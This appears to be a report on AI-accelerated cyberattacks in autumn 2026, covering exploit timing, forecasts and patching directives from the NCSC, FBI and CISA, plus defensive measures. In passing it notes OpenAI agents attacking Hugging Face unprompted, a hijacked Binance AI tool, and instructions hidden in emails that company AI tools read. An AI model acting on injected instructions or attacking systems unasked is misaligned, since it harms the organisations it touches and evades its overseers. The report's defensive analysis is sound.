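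Rapid7, which sells security software, also reports that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws confirmed to have been exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Its figure for 2022 is only seven, but it probably missed many cases that year, since Mandiant tracked 246 exploited flaws from 2021 and 2022 combined. Rapid7 counts only new flaws with high severity scores, which may explain some of the difference. If it did miss many cases in 2022, part of the growth since then comes from better tracking.

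All these figures end in 2025, so they can't confirm or rule out a rise in harm in autumn 2026. They are mainly useful as a baseline for later comparisons.

### Blaming AI for the wrong incidents

In mid-November 2026, many Americans suspected that a series of outages were connected to ARTEX. Microsoft 365 failed on Thursday 12 November, and the next day a fault stopped flights nationwide for hours, just as the FBI published its ARTEX alert. Several large banks had problems on Monday. An FBI post sharing the alert got more than five million views.

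Stanton found no evidence linking any of the outages to ARTEX, and officials had not described them as cyberattacks. Faulty networking equipment caused the Federal Aviation Administration's outage, and Microsoft blamed its own on a technical issue. The National Security Agency's internal network had trouble during scheduled maintenance, though the agency didn't explain exactly what went wrong.

Hackers did exploit a vulnerability that Monday in Optimizely, a service that companies use to improve their websites, and inserted malicious code into sites associated with at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Zoom. Stanton mentions no sign that AI was involved. Anyone who counted the week's disruptions as AI attacks would have mislabelled several equipment failures and possibly an ordinary hack.

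In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The attackers had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but AI was not their main weapon. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI.

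If Segal is right, the theft shows that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to important systems, not that AI has made attackers better at exploiting vulnerabilities. $6.3 billion is so large that misclassifying a single case could determine the total in any estimate of harm.

Japan's figures are harder to interpret. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52, an almost eightfold increase that better detection alone is unlikely to explain.

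But many of these breaches are only thought to involve AI. GMO's investigation linked about 20 targets to the ARTEX system it found. One break-in at a shared supplier can also produce many reports, since every affected customer may have to file one. Until we know how many separate attacks there were and how the attackers got in, we can't assume that all 830 were AI attacks, or that only the 20 or so linked to ARTEX were.

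Errors in the other direction are also likely, because an investigator who finds no ARTEX label will probably record an ordinary break-in.

### Data that would isolate AI's contribution

The most useful addition to the time-to-exploit figures would be a separate median for N-days, calculated the same way every year. It would show whether attackers are getting faster at using patches, without the effect of zero-days or a few extreme cases, but it wouldn't show why.

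Comparing easy flaws with hard ones could help show whether AI adds to the harm or only speeds up familiar attacks. Mandiant's study of 2023 found that a flaw's difficulty and its value to attackers were better predictors of when attackers would exploit it than media coverage or a public exploit. Attackers quickly used a simple flaw in a WordPress shopping add-on once an exploit was available. They took much longer to use a flaw in Fortinet's software, despite immediate attention and public exploits, because they also had to get past several protections.

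AI models that write difficult exploits should make the biggest difference to hard flaws like Fortinet's. If the typical time to exploit fell from 10 days to 8 for easy flaws, but from 60 days to 20 for hard ones, that would point to AI, because better cooperation between criminals would probably speed up both groups by similar proportions. It wouldn't be conclusive, because attackers might have started putting more effort into hard flaws for some other reason.

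Researchers could also follow the same attackers over time. Microsoft has tracked some of the groups that use ARTEX since before the framework existed. If a group averaged two victims a month before adopting it and six afterwards, while similar groups without it stayed at two, AI would be a likely cause of the four extra victims a month. This method wouldn't work for novices, who have no earlier attacks, although their victims may be the clearest cases of added harm.

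To measure attempts, a company could keep the same number of decoy servers online all year and count the attacks on them. Unlike breach reports, these counts don't depend on how well victims recognise AI. But decoys lose nothing when an attacker gets in, so they can't measure damage.

### Losses and insurance claims

Insurance claims would be a better measure of damage, but the published figures are too old to cover the first Claude campaign. Verizon (2026) reports that insurable losses in cyber claims rose from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to about $100,000 in 2024, or around 11% a year. Ordinary inflation explains part of the increase. Verizon warns that AI could make losses harder to limit, but this is a prediction, not a finding from the claims.

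Even newer figures of this kind could mislead, because average losses could fall while total harm grows if AI mostly adds smaller victims. Suppose insurers pay 100 claims of $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. AI then makes it worthwhile to attack smaller businesses, which adds 100 claims of $30,000 each. The total rises to $13 million, but the average claim falls to $65,000.

Insurers would therefore need to publish the number of claims, the total paid, and the number of customers they insure, because selling more policies also produces more claims. They would also need to record whether investigators found evidence of AI use. Claims data would still leave out uninsured businesses, which may include many small ones, and would not measure the harm to South Korean bank customers whose identity numbers were stolen.

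Mandiant's annual breach report follows the calendar year, so its 2027 edition should include all of the autumn's attacks. If Verizon keeps its November-to-October window, its next report will include the first two months of the rise that the NCSC reported, but not November's attacks.

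## Should defenders wait for clearer proof of harm?

Organisations that need a year or more to improve their defences shouldn't wait for clearer proof, because the harm could come before they finish. Waiting makes more sense for expensive measures that they could put in place quickly, or that are worth the money only if the worst forecasts come true.

### Lead times

Suppose a company has an old internet-facing system that would take 18 months to replace. Its managers can start in December 2026, or wait a year for statistics that cover the autumn's attacks. They worry that criminals will get a model as capable as the ones that took over AISI's Zero Energy range, but without their safeguards. That will happen when an open-weight model catches up.

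According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to six months, and the NCSC thinks they will likely match today's best cyber capability during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so with that lag, open-weight models would catch up to it between March and May 2027.

The company is exposed for the months it waits, plus the 18 months of work, minus the months until the capability arrives:

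| Open-weight models catch up in | Exposure if work starts December 2026 | Exposure if work starts December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 14 months | 26 months |
| December 2027 | 6 months | 18 months |
| December 2028 | 0 months | 6 months |

In the last row, the capability arrives at least a year later than the NCSC forecast, and waiting still leaves the company exposed for six months. The company can wait a year without being exposed only if the capability is at least 30 months away. In the first two rows, even starting immediately is too late, so the company also needs temporary protection.

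Proof of harm also takes time. The main breach reports still don't cover the autumn's attacks, so a company that waits for them adds that delay to the 18 months.

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. A company that decided then that its old system was an acceptable risk should reconsider. The agency thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its security standards, but it doesn't treat Zero Energy as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

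### How far behind are open-weight models?

The estimate of four to six months is reasonable, but the lag depends on the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

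AISI cautions that these results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports mixed results from a later joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network, in one of ten attempts, roughly four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It was much further behind on ExploitBench, where the leading American models got their own code to run for 20 of the 41 browser flaws and Kimi K3 did so for none.

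By the end of October, open-weight models could write some browser exploits too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes GLM 5.3 writing working Firefox exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. In June, Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview doing similar work.

Estimates of the lag based on general ability are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January. The lag in hacking may be longer. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from the answers of Anthropic's public models, which block advanced offensive cyber requests. If so, it would have picked up general skills faster than hacking skills.

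The lag also matters less for badly protected systems, such as unpatched servers, because attackers are already using cheap Chinese models to break into them.

### What happened to earlier forecasts

The lead-time argument depends on a forecast, so the accuracy of earlier forecasts matters. The NCSC's assessments use a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means a roughly 25% to 35% chance. If the agency is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events it calls unlikely should happen.

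In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC wrote that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. This is still hard to confirm because published breach statistics don't isolate AI's effect. The NCSC also thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, which proved correct. It expected exploit development to keep relying on human experts in the near term, so any help from AI would go mainly to attackers who were already capable.

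This last prediction was soon out of date. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were at apprentice level in cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. The forecast wasn't strictly wrong, because the relatively unskilled attacker in South Korea struck about nine months after its two-year period ended. But a company that relied on it and waited until January 2026 to start an 18-month project would have had only about half the time it needed before that attack.

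In the next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to stay involved. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Nobody has publicly shown a criminal group doing anything as advanced without supervision, so the forecast may still be right about deliberate attacks, but it underestimated what the technology would be able to do.

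Other parts of the 2025 assessment look accurate. The NCSC warned that technical surprise was likely. It also expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and penetration-testing tools and offer the results to novices. ARTEX had much the same effect, although its developer gave it away.

Later evidence has contradicted several dismissals of the risk. Google's report in May 2026 refuted CSIS's view that AI-powered zero-days were hypothetical. Rohlf's 2024 criticism of the GPT-4 experiment was sound, but his title said that AI agents "can not" exploit known flaws autonomously, and they now do so routinely.

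A warning can seem premature because a rise in attacks may not be recognised until later. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes a warning issued on 22 June 2026 by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. Three months later, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated a rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so attacks may already have been increasing at the time of Martin's report.

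Another forecast failed. Dborin's *Prediction* used the rate at which open-weight models were catching up to predict that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

These are only a few forecasts, but careful forecasters seem to have underestimated what AI would soon be able to do (AISI's trend lines were too slow twice in a row), while those who predicted a rise in attacks expected to see it sooner than they did. Defenders should allow for a delay between a capability and its use in crime, but they can't count on a long one, since by the FBI's dating criminals were using ARTEX within about a month of its release.

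### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

The NCSC updated its outlook in autumn 2026 with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment that runs to 2028, and with its annual review of 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two of the review's main forecasts. The agency thinks it highly likely that by 2028:

- attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, locking up an operator's systems and demanding payment
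- China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations.

The first forecast will be hard to score unless the NCSC defines "AI-powered malware", because it is unclear whether the term covers an old program that a criminal has tidied up with a chatbot. The second may already have come true, since state-backed groups use ARTEX.

The agency considers AI more likely to improve and scale up existing attack methods than to find new vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes its chief executive's forecast, given at a conference in June, that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale. The company with the old system fits that forecast almost exactly.

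The review is also fairly optimistic about defence. Martin quotes the NCSC's belief that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can change them. But the agency adds that this advantage depends on investment, so a defender who waits to invest isn't using it.

### The costs of a false alarm

The case against early alarm is better than its opponents usually admit, because security budgets are limited and money spent on an exotic threat can't pay for basic protection. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review started in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and exploitation of remote services. A company that buys an AI detection product instead of adding a second login check is probably less safe than before, however AI develops.

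Much of the alarm also comes from organisations that benefit from it. AI companies look impressive when their models seem dangerous, security companies sell the protection, and public agencies have budgets to win. The annual review in which the NCSC warned of AI attacks also announced a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national network of defensive AI agents. These interests are a good reason to discount claims about the size of the problem, but not to dismiss the South Korean breaches, which the country's financial regulator counted.

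People tire of repeated warnings. A manager who heard in June that the danger was months away and had seen nothing by October had some reason to ignore the next warning, even though it turned out to be right. False attributions make this worse. Some people who blamed ARTEX for November's unrelated outages will have concluded that the whole thing was invented. Agencies could reduce the problem by giving dates and probabilities that people can check later, as the NCSC partly does.

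Governments can also write bad rules in a hurry. A law that required companies to install every update within a day would stop them from testing updates on a few computers first, and one faulty update could then do more damage than many attackers. A broad ban on AI tools that find vulnerabilities would hinder law-abiding maintainers more than criminals.

Waiting is at least as likely to lead to rushed decisions, though, because governments tend to legislate quickly after a disaster. Early planning can avoid this by settling the response in advance. OpenAI first published its risk framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the dangerous levels of cyber capability that the framework was meant to identify. If no model ever reaches such levels, defining them early will have wasted very little effort.

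Even someone who doubts the more dramatic forecasts can want to start early. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about organisations, the harm may come more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. But defenders are organisations too, and they take a long time to replace old systems, while a criminal can start using a free attack framework without going through a procurement process.

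### Which measures depend on the forecast

Some measures are worth their cost even if AI attacks never get worse than they are today. Installing updates promptly, keeping tested backups, strengthening logins and taking unneeded systems off the internet all protect against ordinary criminals, so defenders have no reason to wait for better evidence before doing any of these.

The case for other measures depends much more on the forecast. These include staffing a team to install patches within hours at any time of day, letting an AI agent shut down systems on its own authority, and rebuilding a network that currently works well. A company can safely postpone measures that it could put in place within a few weeks, but not a rebuild that takes two years.

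Replacing an old system could belong in either group, depending on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose the replacement costs $600,000 and a break-in through the old system would cost $1.2 million. If the company was going to replace the system a year later anyway, replacing it now means spending the money a year early, which costs $48,000 at 8% interest. That is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a break-in by more than 4 percentage points. If the company would otherwise have kept the old system indefinitely, the full $600,000 counts, and the chance would have to fall by more than 50 percentage points over the years the system would have stayed in use. Today's evidence easily justifies the first replacement, but the second needs a fairly pessimistic forecast or an old system that is already in bad shape.

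The company doesn't have to commit to the whole project at once, either. Suppose the first six months are for design and choosing a supplier, and cost $60,000. The company can do that part now and decide about the rest in June 2027, when it will know much more about what open-weight models can do. Deciding then wouldn't delay the project, and the company would lose only the $60,000 if it stopped.

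## How organisations should respond to faster exploitation

Organisations should start by taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, because an attacker who can't reach a system can't exploit it, however quickly AI writes the exploit. They should install patches within hours on systems that have to stay online, and arrange the rest of the network to limit the damage from a break-in when a patch comes too late. Most of this is old advice, but organisations now have much less time to carry it out.

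### Why monthly patching used to work

Many companies install updates once a month, partly because Microsoft publishes most of its Windows fixes on one day each month. A fix released on a random day waits about 15 days on average for the next monthly round. This delay added almost no risk when attackers needed a month or more to turn a fix into an exploit, but if they need only a day, it leaves the company exposed to each flaw for an average of two weeks.

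The US government's previous rule also gave agencies plenty of time to fix flaws that attackers were already known to be using. Agencies had 14 days to fix newer flaws and six months to fix older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

Patching faster helps, but it isn't enough on its own. A company that patches within a day is still late if attackers develop an exploit in an hour, and no patching schedule protects against a zero-day. Measures that work regardless of the attacker's speed therefore matter more than they used to.

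### Taking systems off the internet

The NCSC's advice of 1 December, as KBY Technologies summarises it, begins with internet-facing systems. Organisations should remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it and move many of the remaining systems behind a login gateway or a corporate VPN, so that people must log in before they can reach them. For each system that stays exposed, the NCSC asks whether the organisation knows it is there, maintains it fast enough, can detect suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it.

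Suppose a company has 40 services that anyone on the internet can reach, and each has a 2% chance per year of letting an attacker in. If these chances are independent, the company has a 55% chance of at least one break-in during the year. It then disconnects 15 services that no outsider needs and puts another 10, which only staff use, behind a VPN. Counting the VPN itself, 16 exposed services remain, and the chance of a break-in falls to 28% without any patching.

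The VPN is a more valuable target than any one of the services behind it, because an attacker who breaks into it can reach all ten. It should be among the first systems the company patches. Disconnecting services also doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords on the services still online.

Finding out what is exposed is often the hard part. In its notice of 5 December, the FBI tells organisations to list everything, including applications that individual departments built for themselves and side systems like those that let the attacker into the South Korean banks. KBY Technologies suggests naming an owner for each service and marking those that nobody could patch within a day.

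The FBI also recommends that administration pages for cloud accounts, network equipment and backups be accessible only from trusted networks. This would have stopped most of the Fortinet break-ins in early 2026.

Some systems can't be patched because their makers no longer support them. If an internet-facing system can't be scanned, patched or monitored, the NCSC wants its owner to plan to replace or remove it, and to assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside. That means keeping administrator passwords and sensitive data off the machine. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency's advice in May also included the option of bringing the old technology back into support. This usually costs money, and in November the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

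### Patching the rest within hours

The NCSC now asks organisations to patch systems that have to stay on the internet "within hours (rather than days)". Few organisations are close to this. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop. Verizon's median time for a full fix was 43 days.

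The comparison is a little unfair because a full fix covers every affected computer in the organisation, while the NCSC's deadline applies only to internet-facing systems. The company in the example has 16 of those, and patching them in an afternoon is much easier than patching thousands of laptops.

According to Security Affairs, the NCSC recommends automatic updates wherever possible, along with hot patching, which repairs a running program without waiting for a restart. KBY Technologies advises companies to measure how long a fix takes to get from the software maker to their exposed systems, since many don't know.

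The main objection to fast patching is that updates sometimes break things. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A company that had delayed the update by a few hours would have avoided the crash.

This is a good reason not to update everything at once, but the company could still update within hours. It could install the fix on one exposed service, check for half an hour that customers can still use it, and then update the rest, keeping the old version ready in case something goes wrong. It will still have an occasional outage, which is usually better than a break-in because the company can restore a broken service but can't get stolen data back.

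When no fix exists yet, an organisation can switch off the vulnerable feature, filter out requests that trigger the flaw, or disconnect the service. Filtering is the weakest option because attackers may find a way to reword the request to get past the filter, and an AI agent can try many versions quickly.

### The US government's deadlines

An organisation with thousands of unpatched flaws has to decide which ones need fixing today. On 10 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *BOD 26-04*, a binding operational directive that gives federal agencies new rules for making this decision. According to the directive, attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out.

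The directive covers civilian executive-branch agencies but excludes national security systems and certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, but agencies must review those contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making providers adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026, when the directive's deadlines take full effect for agencies.

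Each deadline depends on four questions:

- Can people reach the vulnerable system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Does exploiting it give the attacker total or only partial control of the system?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw. Each agency has to answer the exposure question itself, because only it knows where its systems are.

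InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, from a company that helps agencies comply, reproduces the deadlines for all 16 combinations. Arranged by exposure, they look like this:

| Known to be exploited | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus triage | 3 days, plus triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
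| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines "next upgrade" as the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Tenable's summary lists a three-day deadline for every exploited flaw that gives total control, but the table allows 14 days if the flaw is neither exposed nor automatable.

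The deadlines depend on a system's current circumstances. Taking a system off the internet lengthens the deadline in six of the eight rows, sometimes from three days to 60. The deadline stays the same if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, can automate the exploitation, and can gain total control through it. An intruder who got in some other way could still use such a flaw to take over machines inside the network within minutes.

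"Triage" means checking whether an attacker got in before the patch, which is necessary because a patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove anyone who has already exploited it. Inside Privacy describes CISA's suggested schedule, which starts when the flaw joins the list of exploited vulnerabilities. Agencies should identify the affected systems within two hours. By the end of the first day, they should have saved evidence from the computers' memory, which disappears when the power goes off, then installed the patch and begun containing any intrusion. They should spend the second day analysing the evidence and finish a report by the end of the third. CISA therefore suggests patching the most dangerous flaws within 24 hours, which is close to what the NCSC wants.

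The short deadlines are feasible only because they apply to very few flaws. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said part of the directive's purpose is to let agencies "defer patching lower priority vulnerabilities".

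### Ranking three flaws

Many organisations instead rank flaws by severity score, a number from 0 to 10 that reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm that would do. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that BOD 26-04 replaced, points out that the basic score does not account for whether attackers are using the flaw. The score also leaves out where the vulnerable system is.

Suppose a company has these three flaws:

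| Flaw | Severity score | Exposed | Known to be exploited | Automatable | Control | Deadline under BOD 26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal database server | 9.8 | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Accounting program on staff laptops | 8.8 | No | No | No, an employee has to open a file | Total | Next upgrade |
| Customer file-transfer server | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial, it reveals stored files | 3 days |

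If the company ranked the flaws by severity score, it would fix the database first and the file-transfer server last. If it can fix one flaw a week, criminals already exploiting the file-transfer flaw elsewhere would have three weeks to steal customers' files. The directive is clearly right to put the file-transfer server first.

If attackers start using the database flaw a week later, the deadline for fixing it drops from 60 days to three, and the company also has to check for intruders. A company that ranks its flaws once a month would miss this change.

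The directive's patching order isn't always the best one. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust says the directive accounts for how badly a flaw affects one system but not for what an attacker could reach from there. If the database server holds passwords for the whole company, 60 days is too long. BeyondTrust sells software for controlling powerful accounts, so Greene has an interest in this argument, but the FBI makes a similar point. It says in its notice that AI agents chain together several minor misconfigurations until they have administrator control, and it recommends fixing whatever lies on a path to critical systems rather than working down a list of severity scores.

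The question about automation may also become harder to answer, because AI agents can increasingly do steps that used to need a person's judgement, such as adapting an exploit to an unusual set-up. If CISA's ratings don't keep up, some flaws will get 14 days when they should get three.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The listing delay matters most for exposed flaws that give attackers total control but can't be exploited automatically, since these have a 14-day deadline until CISA lists them. Enforcement is another weak point, since SecurityWeek reports that the previous directive didn't penalise agencies that missed its deadlines.

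A three-day deadline for fixing flaws is a big improvement on 43 days, though it is still slow if attackers can have an exploit in hours. The order in which an organisation fixes its flaws probably matters more than the exact deadline.

### Limiting what one break-in can reach

Some exploits will arrive before the patch, so the damage will depend on what attackers can reach from the first machine they compromise. The NCSC recommends using passkeys for logins wherever possible. A passkey is a secret key on the user's device that works only with the genuine site, so there is no password for an employee to give away or an AI agent to guess. Where passkeys aren't available, the NCSC recommends a second login check, especially for administrators and remote workers.

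Programs log in to other programs too, often with keys that never expire. The FBI warns that attackers increasingly use these keys because the activity looks like normal business. It recommends replacing them with tokens that expire quickly and permit only one task. If a programmer leaves a key in a public folder and it expires after an hour, an AI agent that finds it two years later can't use it.

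Short-lived access tokens help much less once an attacker's AI agent controls a machine, because the agent can take a fresh token and use it within seconds. The company's protection then comes from limiting what each token allows. A token that can only read one folder of invoices gives the attacker only those invoices, while an all-purpose key might give access to every customer record.

Dividing a network into sections with guarded connections between them has a similar effect, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Both Astra models got through the sections of AISI's Zero Energy range, though nobody was watching for intruders in that test. Crossing between sections takes an intruder extra time and tends to leave traces, so defenders who are watching have a better chance of catching them.

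Companies should also limit what their own AI tools can do. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or invoice that the tool will read. The FBI therefore says that any internal system that reads untrusted outside material should be unable to make payments, alter records or change settings unless a person approves.

### Containing intruders automatically

The FBI noted in its November alert that ARTEX makes enough noise to trigger alarms but works so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response.

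Its December notice therefore recommends that software automatically carry out basic containment steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and disconnecting affected computers from the network. Security staff then review the activity and decide what else to do. Simulations by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in which a defender failed to replace stolen passwords, showed that cancelling credentials is essential.

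A company can do this without handing its network to an AI agent. For example, a fixed rule can disconnect a laptop when it starts trying hundreds of passwords, and the company can test the rule in advance. David Chismon's warning about defensive AI applies mostly to systems that make their own decisions. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), says defenders can still do a lot to make such agents useful. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC on using AI to find weaknesses, investigate alarms and automate parts of the response. The FBI also recommends that companies continuously run automated tests of their own networks, because an occasional penetration test measures only how well a company resists attackers who work at human speed.

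Automatic containment can itself cause outages. If isolating a healthy system costs C and isolating a compromised one avoids a loss of L, isolation is worthwhile on average when the probability that the alarm is real is greater than C / (C + L).

Isolating a laptop because of a false alarm might cost $100 of an employee's time, while stopping a real intruder might save $50,000. Isolation is then worthwhile even if only about one alarm in 500 is real. For a hospital's records system, a false alarm might cost $200,000 and stopping a real intruder might save $1 million, so at least 17% of alarms would have to be real. These figures don't include the danger to patients. The hospital could reasonably let software isolate laptops and cancel passwords, but have a person on call approve anything that affects the records system.

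An attacker who learns the rules could also set off alarms on purpose to make a company shut down its own services. Companies should therefore limit how much the software can disconnect before a person has to step in.

Containing an intrusion late can also be very disruptive, as the European Commission's precautionary shutdowns were. On 30 November, the FBI launched a 90-day campaign to help organisations contain intrusions without interrupting essential services (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*).

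### Rehearsing recovery

Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, says in a video quoted by Otto that "no defense stops every intrusion." The NCSC accordingly advises organisations to keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack.

Testing backups matters because restoring from them often goes worse than expected the first time. Copying 40 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, for example, takes almost four days even if nothing goes wrong, and copying is only part of the restoration. A company that learns this in a rehearsal can buy a faster connection or decide which systems to restore first. It may also find that its instructions for restoring the network are stored on that network, where staff may not be able to reach them during an outage.

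Attackers who want a ransom have good reason to destroy the backups first. One of the Countershift campaign's six topics is outages that disable recovery systems, and the FBI says backup platforms should be reachable only from trusted networks. It is safest to keep at least one copy that no administrator account on the main network can delete, because an intruder may be using one of those accounts.

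Backups don't undo data theft. Even if the South Korean banks had restored every system within an hour, criminals would still have had their customers' identity numbers.

### Hospitals, factories and small organisations

Wiley Rein warns that people may mistake CISA's deadlines for a schedule that every organisation should follow. CISA has encouraged this to some extent. AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence and security technology, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the directive's measures. The directive's way of ranking flaws would suit almost any organisation, but meeting its deadlines requires staff that many don't have.

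A dental practice with ten employees has no staff to install patches overnight, but it can turn on automatic updates and leave its email and files to a large provider with overnight staff. It may then have no internet-facing systems of its own to patch, but many customers then depend on the same supplier, as ConnectWise's customers did.

Patching is harder for hospitals and industrial plants because they can't restart their equipment whenever a fix comes out. A scanner may need its manufacturer's approval for every update, and a water plant may stop its pumps for maintenance only twice a year. For these machines, even the directive's 60-day deadline is often impossible to meet. Wiley Rein notes that CISA tells agencies to contact it when a patch is severely difficult to install, but a private hospital has to work out an alternative itself.

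The usual substitute for patching industrial equipment is isolation. A plant can remove every route from the internet to the equipment, make engineers connect through one closely watched computer, and block all traffic except the few connections the equipment needs. Industrial machines tend to send the same messages all day, so an unusual message stands out more than it would on an office network. The flaw remains, but an attacker has to get through several other systems to use it.

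AISI's tests on its simulated industrial network, Cooling Tower, suggest that isolation helps but isn't enough, since a newer version of Mythos Preview sometimes got through where the first version had failed. A plant that depends on isolation for six months at a time should therefore expect it to fail at some point, and practise running its pumps by hand. Operators who can do that for a few days can also cut the link to the office network as soon as an alarm goes off.

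## How software makers and AI developers can reduce the supply of exploits

Software makers can reduce the supply of exploits by shipping fixes faster and writing code with fewer exploitable flaws. AI developers can help by paying for fixes as well as discoveries, because AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Limits on AI models probably delay the hardest attacks by several months but do little to protect poorly secured systems.

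### The race between finding and fixing

A flaw that a defender finds stays dangerous until developers write and release a fix and users install it. In the meantime, attackers can find the flaw on their own, or by studying the fix once it is published.

A fix can therefore make some users less safe. Suppose 1,000 companies run a program with an unnoticed flaw, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding it within a year. Without a fix, an average of 100 companies are exposed to attack that year. If the maker publishes a fix, attackers will almost certainly learn about the flaw. The fix then halves the number of exposed companies to 50 if 950 install it before an exploit appears, but doubles the number to 200 if only 800 do.

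A fix reduces exposure if the share of users who install it too late is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. AI makes attackers more likely to find the flaw, but it also helps them turn a fix into an exploit faster, so more users install the fix too late. Over several years, attackers would probably find most of the flaws that a model can find, so fixing them is the better choice even when many users are slow to update.

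### What Glasswing and Daybreak have fixed

Project Glasswing began with a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic provided credits for using its models and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June. In August the company added a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to SecurityWeek.

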